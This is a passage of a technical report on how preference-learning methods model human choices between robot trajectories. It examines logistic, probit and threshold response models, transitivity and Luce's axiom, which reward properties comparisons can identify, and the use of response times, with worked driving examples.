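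Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called independence of irrelevant alternatives quite unrealistic in many choice situations and attributed the logit model's appeal to its computational simplicity. The objection does not directly affect the pairwise formula, because a query with two trajectories has no third option that could duplicate one of them. It does apply when a query shows three or more trajectories, so it helps to avoid near-duplicates there.

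### From tournaments to trajectories

The ratio form is older than Luce's axiom. Ernst Zermelo used it in the 1920s to rate players in tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry reintroduced it in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. They gave each item i a positive score p_i and set the probability that i beats j to p_i/(p_i + p_j). Chess ratings use the same curve in different units, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. In this report's notation, β would be about 0.006 per rating point.

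These models estimate a separate score for each item, which works when the same few items are compared repeatedly. A robot can produce infinitely many trajectories, and a score for one would not help with another that nobody has compared. McFadden's conditional logit model, published in 1974, instead computes each option's score, or utility, from its known characteristics, usually as a weighted sum. For someone choosing between a car and a bus, the characteristics could be travel time and cost, and the analyst estimates their weights from people's choices. Using trajectory features as the characteristics gives the linear reward with a softmax response.

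The logit formula already existed in 1974. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, McFadden's innovation was to derive it from an economic theory in which each member of a population picks the option with the highest utility. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), McFadden remarked that such models could be "used (misused)" in empirical work without reference to a theory of choice.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues introduce the softmax formula in a single line, as a routinely used model supported by neuroscience and psychology. They cite Luce's book, a textbook on travel demand, a brain study of exploratory decisions and a paper on how children learn other people's preferences. These sources give reasonable grounds for trying the model, but none of them is about people comparing robot trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues list the accuracy of their model of the human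 as a limitation.

### Other curves

If we keep Thurstone's normal distribution, we get the probit curve. Bıyık and colleagues used it in the mini-golf study, where the chance of choosing A is Φ((R(A) − R(B))/(√2 s)). Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and s is the standard deviation of the noise on each trajectory. This model is the simplest case of Thurstone's law, in which the noise is independent across items and has the same standard deviation for each.

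A cruder model assumes that the person picks the better trajectory with a constant probability, such as 0.9, however large the gap in reward. Some implementations replace the logistic function with min(1, exp(β w·ψ)) to speed up sampling from the posterior. The logarithm of this function is zero when the candidate weights agree with the answer and β w·ψ otherwise, so it takes very little computation.

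The table gives the value that each formula assigns to the answer "A". The probit column uses the noise level that brings the probit curve closest to the logistic curve.

| β w·ψ | Logistic | Probit | Constant 10% error | min(1, exp(β w·ψ)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 (a tie) | 1.000 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.278 | 0.100 | 0.368 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.120 | 0.100 | 0.135 |
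| −4 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.100 | 0.018 |
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 0.100 | 0.0025 |

The logistic and probit curves never differ by as much as 0.01. For the pair A and B at β = 5, it would take several thousand answers to the same query to tell them apart reliably. In the tails, however, the probit probability falls much faster. When β w·ψ goes from −4 to −8, the logistic probability of a mistaken "A" falls from about 1 in 56 to 1 in 3,000, while the probit probability falls from 1 in 107 to roughly 1 in 770,000. If the person presses the wrong button on an easy question, the mistake therefore shifts the weights much more under the probit model.

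For ordinary pairs, the choice between the logistic and probit curves is therefore mostly a matter of convenience. The logistic formula is easy to compute with any number of options. The probit model can allow for options that resemble each other, which is why Wise and Hausman preferred it. With more than a few options, however, its probabilities require integrals over several variables at once.

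A model with a constant error rate differs from the logistic curve on both close and obvious pairs. If the error rate is 10 per cent, the probability of choosing A jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 as soon as A's reward exceeds B's, and mistakes are as common on obvious pairs as on hard ones. An answer is then evidence of which trajectory probably has the higher reward, but not of how large the difference is. Christiano and colleagues combine the two models by adding a 10 per cent chance of a random answer to the logistic curve. The probability follows the curve when the rewards are close, but never drops below 0.05 for either answer.

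The sampling shortcut almost equals the logistic function for answers that strongly contradict the weights, a range where the probit curve is inaccurate. The shortcut's error is largest at equal rewards, where it assigns 1 to both answers, so its values are not probabilities. Normalizing the posterior would cancel a constant factor, but this error varies with the weights.

Suppose the person answers "B", and the belief is split evenly between the true weights, (0.6, −0.8), and an alternative, (0.1, −0.9). B has the higher reward under both, by 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. At β = 5, the logistic model gives the answer a probability of 0.73 under the true weights and 0.98 under the alternative, which moves the belief to 43% on the true weights and 57% on the alternative. The shortcut gives the answer a probability of 1 under both, so the belief stays evenly split.

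All four formulas treat every item as equally hard to judge. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* drops that assumption for text by learning a probability distribution over ratings for each response. If a response divides readers, its distribution can have two peaks, one high and one low. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4 per cent over earlier reward models. The method also differs from those models in other ways, so the gains do not isolate the effect of the shape of the noise.

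### Letting the person answer "About Equal"

So far the person has had to choose A or B, even when she could barely tell them apart. Thurstone excluded "equal" judgements too, though he conceded that people probably do not register very small differences correctly. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues add a third answer, "About Equal", using a threshold δ for the smallest difference that the person can perceive. They build on a 1977 model by K. Krishnan. With β = 1, the formulas are

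P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(B) = 1/(1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The formulas seem less arbitrary if we think of the person as comparing noisy impressions of A and B. The person picks A only if its noisy total exceeds B's by more than δ, picks B only if the reverse holds, and otherwise says they are about equal. The third formula, for "about equal", is 1 minus the first two. If δ is zero, the probability of "about equal" is zero and the model reduces to the ordinary logistic one.

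When the rewards are equal and δ = 1, P(A) and P(B) are both 1/(1 + e), or 0.269. The probability of "About Equal" is (e² − 1) × 0.269 × 0.269 = 0.462, and the three add up to 1. In the running example, where B is better by 0.2, the probabilities are 0.231 for A, 0.310 for B and 0.458 for "About Equal". To use another value of β, we multiply both rewards by it. At β = 5, the same pair gives 0.119 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.381 for "About Equal". B's probability is 0.500 because the scaled gap, 5 × 0.2 = 1, equals the threshold δ.

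Adding an "About Equal" answer breaks Luce's axiom because it changes the odds of A over B, from 0.82 to 0.75 at β = 1. Close calls are now answered "About Equal", and B wins a larger share of the rest. An algorithm that discarded the "About Equal" answers and applied the ordinary formula to the others would therefore overestimate the reward difference.

In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, offering the third answer consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. This is partly a result of the simulations' design, because the simulated users followed these same formulas with δ = 1 and so answered "About Equal" on many of the pairs they might have got wrong. The researchers also describe how to learn a separate δ for each user, and report that the extra parameter caused no trouble in practice. Their studies with people offered only A or B, so they provide no evidence on whether real users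 would choose "About Equal" as often as the formula predicts.

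## What does the model assume about a person's consistency?

The logistic model allows a person to contradict herself, but it makes the strong assumption that how often she does so depends only on the difference in reward between the two trajectories. Contradictions should be common when the rewards are nearly equal and rare when one trajectory is much better.

Suppose a person picks the better of two trajectories with probability 0.7, and later sees the same pair again. She picks the better one both times with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and the worse one both times with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Her answers therefore agree 58 per cent of the time and differ 42 per cent of the time, even though what she wants has not changed. For trajectories A and B in the running example, her two answers agree 50.5 per cent of the time at β = 1, 61 per cent at β = 5 and 96 per cent at β = 20.

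Low agreement is therefore evidence against the model only on pairs with a large reward difference. The exception is agreement reliably below 50 per cent, which would contradict the model on any pair, because the predicted probability of giving the same answer twice, p² + (1 − p)², is never less than one half.

### What the formula leaves out

The model sets the log-odds of choosing A to β w·ψ, with the same β and w for every query. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, uses a more general formula, η + βΔ, where Δ is the reward difference and both η and β can vary between queries. Here η is a bias towards one answer that is unrelated to the reward. The formula draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people examine their options only as far as the benefit justifies the effort. When the relevant evidence is hard to find, β is small.

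The standard model sets η to zero, keeps β constant and also keeps the weights constant. People can easily break each of these restrictions.

The model assumes that a person's weights stay the same throughout the session, so the algorithm uses all her answers to estimate a single w. Suppose the driver grows impatient with slow cars, and halfway through the session her weights change from (0.6, −0.8) to (0.8, −0.6). At β = 5, she picks B over A 73 per cent of the time before the change and 27 per cent afterwards. Over the whole session that averages 50 per cent, which looks like indifference, although she preferred B in the first half and A in the second.

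The model assumes that the person considers every listed feature in each comparison, because the reward difference includes them all. If she watches only the road ahead and misses a car close behind, she compares A and B on speed alone. The difference becomes +0.6, and at β = 5 she picks A 95 per cent of the time. If she notices the other car in half of her viewings, she picks A 61 per cent of the time, although B is better by her own weights. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. Both can produce answers near 50–50, and the standard model represents both as small reward differences.

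The model assumes that, for a given β, a person's error rate depends only on the reward difference between the two trajectories. One pair might show two cars on an empty road, one slightly slower, with a feature difference of (−1/3, 0). Another might compare a fast car right behind another car with a slow car that has plenty of room, with a feature difference of (3, 2.5). The reward difference is −0.2 in both pairs, so at β = 5 the model predicts the worse choice 27 per cent of the time. But the first pair involves no trade-off, and someone who likes speed has no reason to pick the slower car, while the second requires her to weigh a large gain against a large loss. The length and complexity of the clips aren't in the formula either, so the model predicts as many errors for a minute in dense traffic as for five seconds on a straight road if the reward difference is the same.

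The model accounts for the difficulty of choosing between options with similar rewards. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of choosing between speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, where the model correctly predicts many errors. They also let each query have a cost, which can reflect how long it takes to answer, how many similar queries the person has seen or how hard the question is to interpret. This cost affects which query the robot asks, but the probability of a mistake still depends only on the rewards.

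The model uses one β for all queries, but even if every clip were equally easy to judge, the person might answer carefully at the start and carelessly after an hour. If β falls from 5 to 1, the probability that she picks B over A falls from 73 to 55 per cent. No single β fits both halves of the session. The same problem arises when researchers pool answers from careful and careless people.

The model assumes that the order of the clips doesn't affect the person's choice. Swapping them changes the sign of ψ, and since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), each trajectory keeps its probability. Suppose, though, that the person favours whichever clip she sees first by 0.5 in log-odds. At β = 5, she picks B 82 per cent of the time when it comes first and 62 per cent when it comes second. Randomising the order largely corrects the average, which is 72 per cent compared with the model's 73, but the formula still omits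 the effect of order on each answer.

The model assumes that a person's answers are independent given the weights, which is why the algorithm can multiply their probabilities. A person breaks this assumption if she remembers choosing B and repeats it to seem consistent, or if she picks A because she has chosen B four times in a row. If her errors are independent, asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer raises a 70 per cent chance of the better choice to 78 per cent. If she repeats her first answer from memory, the extra answers add no information, but the algorithm still counts them as new evidence.

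While the weights w are unknown, answers are not independent. Suppose the belief is split evenly between (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). At β = 5, the predicted chance of "B" is 50 per cent before the first answer and 61 per cent after one "B", because that answer makes the first candidate more likely. This is why Bıyık and Sadigh call independence "not a valid assumption" when an algorithm chooses a batch of queries in advance. They still treat the answers as independent for any given w.

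### Judging the clip or the decisions in it

The model also assumes that a person judges what happens in the clip rather than the quality of the driving decisions. If each step has a reward, she compares the sums of the rewards in the two clips, known as partial returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a driving example in which this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no collision, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer the second.

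They propose that people compare regret instead, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. When every action has a certain outcome, the formula is

regret = V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the highest total reward still achievable from a state. Suppose a crash costs 10, a scrape costs 1 and everything else is worth zero. The first car starts safely, so V(start) is 0, but by the end it cannot avoid the crash, so V(end) is −10 and the regret is 10. The second car could at best escape with a scrape, so V(start) is −1. It collects −1 and ends safely, for a regret of 0. Partial return favours the first clip by 1, and regret favours the second by 10.

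The partial-return and regret models also differ in how they treat luck. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and happens to meet nobody has made a bad decision with a good outcome. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the partial-return model as always basing preferences on outcomes. When chance is involved, Knox and colleagues define regret by the expected result of each action, so the lucky driver still has positive regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) lists a third possibility, that people judge the change in expected return over the clip.

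A regret model assumes that the person can recognise good decisions, which is also demanding. This is more plausible for driving than for controlling an unfamiliar robot. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. They also keep the logistic curve and change only its input, so a regret model still needs the other assumptions, such as constant β and independent answers.

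The two models agree if both trajectories start in the same state, run until the task is over and involve no chance. But a ten-second driving trajectory usually ends in the middle of the task. A designer who scores whole trajectories can reduce the problem by adding a feature for danger in the final state, which would lower the reward of the car approaching the wall. This works only if the designer anticipated the danger.

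### Transitivity and adding log-odds

The model also restricts how a person's answers to different queries relate to each other. Transitivity ordinarily means that someone who prefers trajectory X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Since people's answers vary, researchers use versions of transitivity defined in terms of probabilities.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a person picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, then she also picks X over Z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity adds that she must pick X over Z at least as often as she picks X over Y, and at least as often as she picks Y over Z. The logistic model implies both, because the reward gap between X and Z is the sum of the X–Y and Y–Z gaps, neither of which is negative, and the probability of picking the first option never falls as its reward advantage grows.

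It also implies a much more exact condition, which is Luce's product rule written in log-odds:

log-odds(X over Y) + log-odds(Y over Z)
= β w·[φ(X) − φ(Y)] + β w·[φ(Y) − φ(Z)]
= β w·[φ(X) − φ(Z)]
= log-odds(X over Z)

In the logistic model, the log-odds of choosing X over Z equal the log-odds of X over Y plus the log-odds of Y over Z, because the features of Y cancel. If a person chooses X over Y with probability 0.7 and Y over Z with probability 0.7, each log-odds is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The sum is 1.695, so the model predicts that they choose X over Z with probability σ(1.695) = 0.845. If they instead choose X over Z 75 per cent of the time, their choices satisfy weak and strong stochastic transitivity but don't fit the model.

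| Condition, given 0.7 for X over Y and for Y over Z | Probability of X over Z |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.7 |
| Constant error rate of 30% | exactly 0.7 |
| Logistic curve | exactly 0.845 |
| Probit curve | exactly 0.853 |

A sensible-looking rule can violate even the weak condition. Suppose a driver picks the faster of two cars when their closeness differs by less than 0.3, and otherwise picks the one with more room. X, Y and Z have speeds of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1 and closeness of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. She prefers X to Y and Y to Z because the first in each pair is faster, but she prefers Z to X because their closeness differs by 0.4 and Z has more room. No reward function can reproduce all three choices, however many features it has.

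A person's choice probabilities can form a cycle even if her preferences are never circular. Suppose a passenger cares only about speed on a third of days, only about comfort on another third, and only about room on the rest. From best to worst, the trajectories rank X, Y, Z for speed; Y, Z, X for comfort; and Z, X, Y for room. Her preferences are transitive on any one day, but over many days she picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X two thirds of the time each. Her weights change from day to day, which violates the model's assumption that they are fixed, but her answers look the same as if her preferences were circular.

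### A test that needs no reward

The log-odds of choosing Z over X are minus the log-odds of choosing X over Z, so additivity means that the log-odds sum to zero around the cycle from X to Y to Z and back to X. The same is true of longer cycles. A researcher can check this from choice frequencies without knowing the weights or even the features. If a person picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X with probability 0.7 each, the sum is 2.54 instead of the zero the model requires.

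Conversely, Xing shows that if the compared pairs link all the trajectories together and the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, then some set of scores reproduces every choice probability exactly. Setting one trajectory's score to zero and adding up log-odds along a chain of comparisons gives the score of any other trajectory. Two chains that lead to the same trajectory form a cycle, so they give the same score. The scores are unique except for a constant added to all of them.

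The condition can fail even when a person answers every query correctly more often than not. In one of Xing's examples, three items have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a person compares the lower two carefully but pays less attention to the other pairs. Her log-odds are 0.4 for first over second, 2.0 for second over third and 0.4 for first over third, so she picks the better item 60, 88 and 60 per cent of the time. These choices satisfy weak transitivity. But under the model, the first two log-odds imply that she should pick the first item over the third 92 per cent of the time, and the log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.0 instead of zero. Differences in β between queries generally violate the condition and can make the fitted rewards misleading.

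Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test can detect that no score fits a person's answers but can't show that a fitting score represents what the person would want on reflection. If a driver never notices closeness, she still passes, because her answers are consistent with a reward for speed alone. A viewer who gives every clip with a red car the same bonus also passes, since the bonus acts like extra reward.

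The test also requires many answers. With 100 answers to each of three pairs, where the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.845, sampling error alone gives the estimated sum a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the person instead picks X over Z with probability 0.7, the true sum is 0.85, only about two standard deviations from zero. Few people would answer 300 of these questions, and those who did would remember their earlier answers. Researchers can pool answers from different people instead, but then a failure may only mean that people differ. Xing pooled votes on language models from the website Chatbot Arena, and they failed the test by a small margin.

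Because the reward is linear, consistency can also be tested without showing any trajectory twice. Predictions depend only on ψ, so if the feature differences of two pairs sum to that of a third pair, their log-odds must sum in the same way. At β = 5, the driver's log-odds should be 3 for a pair that differs by (1, 0), −4 for one that differs by (0, 1) and −1 for one that differs by (1, 1), even if the three pairs consist of six unrelated clips. However, a failure is harder to interpret in this version of the test, because it could come from a missing feature, such as speed times closeness, instead of inconsistent answers.

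### When there is a third option

When a query contains three or more trajectories, the softmax formula also requires Luce's choice axiom. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one trajectory over another stay the same whatever other trajectories are in the query, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives Luce's original form of the axiom, in which the probability of choosing an option from a large set equals the probability that the choice falls in a smaller subset containing that option, times the probability of choosing the option when only the subset is offered. The two forms are equivalent when each option in any pair has some chance of being chosen.

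*The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) quotes Debreu's own counterexample at length. It uses three recordings: one of a Debussy quartet and two of Beethoven's eighth symphony, played by the same orchestra under different conductors. A listener picks Debussy over either Beethoven recording with probability 3/5 and is indifferent between the two conductors. These pairwise probabilities are consistent with scores of 3, 2 and 2, so the formula predicts that she picks Debussy with probability 3/7 when all three are on offer. Although she prefers Debussy, she would then choose Beethoven more often than not, only because there were two recordings of it. It seems more natural that she would still choose Debussy 3/5 of the time and split the rest between the conductors.

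Trajectories always have near-duplicates, because a robot can always move a centimetre further to the left. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) consider a robot with two equally good paths, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. Adding two more paths on the right, similar to the first, lowers the predicted probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.25. To correct this, they divide exp(R) for each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are. If the three paths on the right count as near-copies, the value for each falls to a third, and the probability of going left returns to 0.5.

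Adding an option can also make people more likely to choose a similar one. Kruis and colleagues cite an experiment in which the share of people who chose a nice pen over six dollars rose from 36 to 46 per cent when a worse pen was added. A softmax model with fixed rewards can't produce this increase, because a new option can only lower the probability of the others.

Queries with only two trajectories avoid the problem of duplicates, but the person may still compare each trajectory with those she saw earlier. Trajectory A may look mild after a series of reckless trajectories, much as the nice pen looked better next to the worse one.

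Similarity also matters within a pair. Trajectory A′ is the same as A but leaves slightly more room, with closeness 0.95 instead of 1.0. Its reward is only 0.04 higher, so at β = 5 the model predicts that she picks A′ over A 55 per cent of the time. But if the clips are otherwise identical, the extra room may be easy to see, and she might pick A′ 95 per cent of the time. Because log-odds add in this model and she picks A over B 27 per cent of the time, she would then have to pick A′ over B 87 per cent of the time, an implausibly large change for so little extra room.

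The correction by Bobu and colleagues does not help here if it counts only the two trajectories in the query. The similarity between A and A′ is symmetric, so the correction divides both values of exp(R) by the same number, which leaves the logistic formula unchanged.

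## Which properties of the reward can comparisons reveal?

Even unlimited answers that follow the logistic model exactly would not determine everything about a person's reward. A property of the reward is identifiable if the answer probabilities determine it, so that unlimited data would reveal it. These probabilities depend only on β w·ψ, so comparisons cannot distinguish two rewards that give the same β w·ψ for every pair shown.

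### What cancels in a comparison

Adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward does not change the answers. If trajectories A and B score 10.1 and 10.3 instead of 0.1 and 0.3, the difference is still −0.2. Someone who finds both trajectories reckless can therefore give the same answers as someone who would be happy with either.

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant reward per second. If every clip lasts ten seconds, a bonus of 0.1 per second adds 1 to the total for both clips and cancels. The constant matters when the agent controls how long it acts. On a real trip, for example, the same bonus would reward a car for arriving late. The designer has to set the constant by other means or show clips of different lengths.

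A feature that has the same value in both clips also cancels. If it rains in both clips of every pair, the answers contain no information about how much the person dislikes driving in the rain.

### Features that change together

Suppose all the clips come from dense traffic, where a car that drives one unit faster also ends up one unit closer to the car ahead. Every feature difference then has the form (k, k), and the reward difference is k times the sum of the two weights. We can learn this sum from the answers, but not the individual weights.

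| Weights | Reward difference in dense traffic, ψ = (1, 1) | Reward difference on an open road, ψ = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.8) | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| (0.2, −0.4) | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Comparisons in dense traffic cannot distinguish these three candidates, however many are collected. But on an open road, where the car can speed up without approaching anyone, the first two give faster driving a higher reward and the last gives it a lower one.

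In general, the answers identify the weights only in directions spanned by the feature differences shown. With two features, identifying both weights takes at least two pairs whose feature differences are not proportional. If the two features almost always change together, their separate weights are identifiable in principle, but estimating them can take a great many answers.

### Scale and noise

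Comparisons identify only the product βw. A person with β = 5 and weights w = (0.6, −0.8) chooses with the same probabilities as a person with β = 1 and w = (3, −4). For A against B, the log-odds are 5 × (−0.2) = −1 for the first person and 3 − 4 = −1 for the second, and the log-odds match on every other pair too. We can describe either person as having weak preferences and little noise, or strong preferences and more noise. The direction of βw = (3, −4) gives the trade-off between the features, and its length, 5, gives the strength of the preferences relative to the noise.

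The usual remedy is to limit w to a length of at most 1, on the grounds that rescaling the weights leaves the preferences unchanged. Bıyık and Sadigh do this, and so do Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*. Both papers also fix β at 1.

The justification is correct for error-free preferences but not for the softmax formula with β fixed at 1, where halving the weights keeps the same preferences but makes the answers noisier. The length of w then plays the role of β, so limiting it assumes that the person makes mistakes at or above some minimum rate.

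For a feature difference of (1, 1), limiting the weight vector to length 1 caps the predicted choice probability at 0.804. Someone who answers this query the same way 95 per cent of the time has log-odds of 2.94. Matching that rate would require a weight vector with a length of at least 2.08, so the model cannot fit this person's choices even with more data.

The limit can also distort the direction of the weights. Suppose the person with βw = (3, −4) answers a very large number of queries, split equally between the feature differences (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). She picks the better trajectory 95, 98 and 73 per cent of the time, respectively. With β = 1 and weights no longer than 1, the model cannot predict more than 73 per cent for either of the first two. The best fit is about (0.46, −0.89), which implies one unit of closeness is worth 1.9 units of speed, when the true figure is 1.33. More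 answers to the same queries won't correct the error. A researcher can avoid it by fixing the length at 1 and estimating β separately, or by leaving the length free and rescaling the weights afterwards.

### What mistakes reveal

If the person never made mistakes, each answer would divide the space of possible weights in two and rule out one side. Her answers to those three queries would show that she likes speed, dislikes closeness, and gives closeness the larger weight. Both (0.6, −0.8) and (0.1, −0.9) fit those answers, so repeating the queries would never distinguish them. To narrow the range, the algorithm would have to find new pairs for which the remaining candidate weights predict different answers.

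Repeating queries does help when answers are noisy. At β = 5, she picks the faster car in 95.3 per cent of queries with ψ = (1, 0) (log-odds of 3) and the closer car in 1.8 per cent of queries with ψ = (0, 1) (log-odds of −4). These two frequencies determine βw exactly. Her mistakes therefore provide information about the strength of her preferences that perfect answers would not.

This calculation works only if the response model is right. If she instead makes mistakes on 10 per cent of queries regardless of the reward difference, it gives log-odds of 2.2 and −2.2, and speed and closeness appear equally important. Strong preferences are also hard to measure this way because they produce few mistakes. With an error rate of 1.8 per cent, 50 answers have a 40 per cent chance of containing no mistakes, and an error-free record would fit any stronger preference even better.

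Decisions made under uncertainty about the facts can also reveal how strong a preference is, even if the person deciding makes no random mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats the patient whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. One who starts treating at 10 per cent therefore considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

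Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from ln(2/δ)/(pε) decisions, where p is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. But if every test is conclusive, doctors with different values of c make the same decisions, so no algorithm can recover c.

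The paper is purely theoretical. It assumes that people minimise expected cost and that the observer knows how likely each outcome is. It also covers doctors who ignore some of the evidence, a systematic error that Laidlaw and Russell say noisy-choice models cannot handle. Their result therefore does not support inferring the strength of a preference from error rates, but it suggests another kind of query. We could offer the driver a choice between trajectory B and a gamble that gives the trajectory with reward 0.44 with probability p, and trajectory A otherwise. If she maximises expected reward, she prefers the gamble once p exceeds 0.2/0.34, or about 0.59. This threshold is the ratio of B's advantage over A to the other trajectory's advantage over A, and we can find it even if she never makes a mistake.

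### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the time they take is further evidence of its strength. The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes choices and times together. While a person compares A and B, her evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate equal to the reward difference d, with random fluctuations. She chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at a, or B when it reaches −a. The model then gives

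P(A over B) = σ(2ad)

average decision time = (a/d) tanh(ad), or a² when d = 0

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The choice formula is the logistic model with β = 2a, so a person with a higher barrier takes longer and makes fewer mistakes. For the driver with β = 5, the barrier is 2.5. The times in the table are in seconds if the fluctuations have a variance of 1 per second.

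| Feature difference | Reward difference | Probability of choosing the better trajectory | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.2 | 0.731 | 5.8 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.953 | 3.8 |
| (0, 1) | −0.8 | 0.982 | 3.0 |
| (1, −1) | 1.4 | 0.999 | 1.8 |

Between the last two rows, the choice probability rises by less than 2 percentage points, while the decision time falls by about 40 per cent. Telling these preferences apart would require far fewer measured decision times than choices.

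The times can also separate scale from noise. The person with β = 1 and weights (3, −4) makes the same choices as the driver with β = 5, but her barrier is 0.5. She takes an average of 0.23 seconds to choose between A and B, and the driver takes 25 times as long. This comparison assumes that the fluctuations are equally large in everyone. Multiplying the drift, the barrier and the size of the fluctuations by the same number changes neither the choices nor the times, so the unit of reward is still a convention.

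*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this model to learn linear rewards. If we code the answers as +1 for A and −1 for B, the average answer divided by the average decision time equals d/a. This ratio is linear in the weights, so linear regression can estimate them up to a scale factor. Like the choice-only method, this method requires feature differences that span the feature space.

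Li and colleagues tested the method on data from three food-choice experiments, with 42, 31 and 39 participants. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and used it to simulate new answers. An algorithm then had a limited amount of each simulated person's time to find that person's favourite option. It picked the wrong option less often when it used decision times than when it used choices alone. The advantage is plausible, but the simulated people followed the model exactly, so the test does not show how much real response times would help.

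Later work has done more to improve the statistical methods than to add evidence about people. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that for linear rewards, the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially with the length of the true weight vector, but much more slowly when the estimate also uses response times. Their method tolerates small errors in the estimated average response times. It did better than learning from choices alone in simulations with linear rewards, neural networks and pairs of images, but all the response times were simulated. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the approach to other models of decision-making.

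Raw response times are hard to compare between people because some people are slower. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore ranks response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one person. The method assumes that faster answers within a group mean stronger preferences, but it does not need a formula for the relationship. In tests with simulated response times, it matched the accuracy of a choice-only model while using 61 to 83 per cent of the data.

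Researchers often pool answers from many people, which makes it harder to recover the strength of preferences. Suppose 40 per cent of people prefer A by 1.0 and 60 per cent prefer B by 0.4. The average reward difference favours A by 0.16, but at β = 5, A gets only 47 per cent of the votes. Researchers cannot recover the average from choices alone, because a population that mildly prefers B could vote the same way.

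Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that response times can recover the average weights even if each anonymous person answers only once. On synthetic data and a dataset of real choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, their estimator performed as well as one given the barrier, while the choice-only estimate remained biased. However, they assume that everyone has the same barrier, which amounts to assuming the same β. If some people are just quicker to commit, the method treats their fast answers as strong preferences and gives them too much influence. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which uses response times to adapt a model to new people, goes further and fixes the barrier at one half.

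None of these experiments measured how long people took to compare robot trajectories. Someone watching a ten-second clip may decide halfway through or wait until the end, so the recorded time could depend more on the clip than on her preference.

### When the direction is enough

Because comparisons reveal the direction of the weights but not their scale, researchers usually evaluate an estimate with the alignment metric. Bıyık and Sadigh compute it as

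m = (w_true · ŵ) / (‖w_true‖ ‖ŵ‖)

where ŵ is the average of the belief about the weights and ‖w‖ is the length of w. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. An estimate of (3, −4) scores 1 against true weights of (0.6, −0.8). Computing the metric requires the true weights, so researchers can use it in simulations but not with real people.

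The direction of the weight vector is enough to choose the best trajectory because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. It is also enough to choose between gambles by expected reward, because that choice depends only on the relative sizes of the reward differences.

An estimate with an alignment close to 1 can still get an important comparison wrong. The distorted estimate (0.46, −0.89) has an alignment of 0.987, but it ranks two trajectories with a feature difference of (1.5, 1) in the wrong order. An estimate with a lower alignment can also lead to the right choice. The estimate (0.8, −0.6) has an alignment of 0.96 and ranks A above B, but if the car can also follow the trajectory with speed 1.0 and closeness 0.2, the estimate correctly ranks that trajectory as the best of the three.

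In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that a reward estimate should be judged by the behaviour it produces, since many different weights can lead to the same behaviour. They consider measures such as whether two rewards predict the same answers or rank trajectories similarly. They recommend using trajectories from the setting where the robot will be used, because these measures depend on which trajectories the researcher includes.

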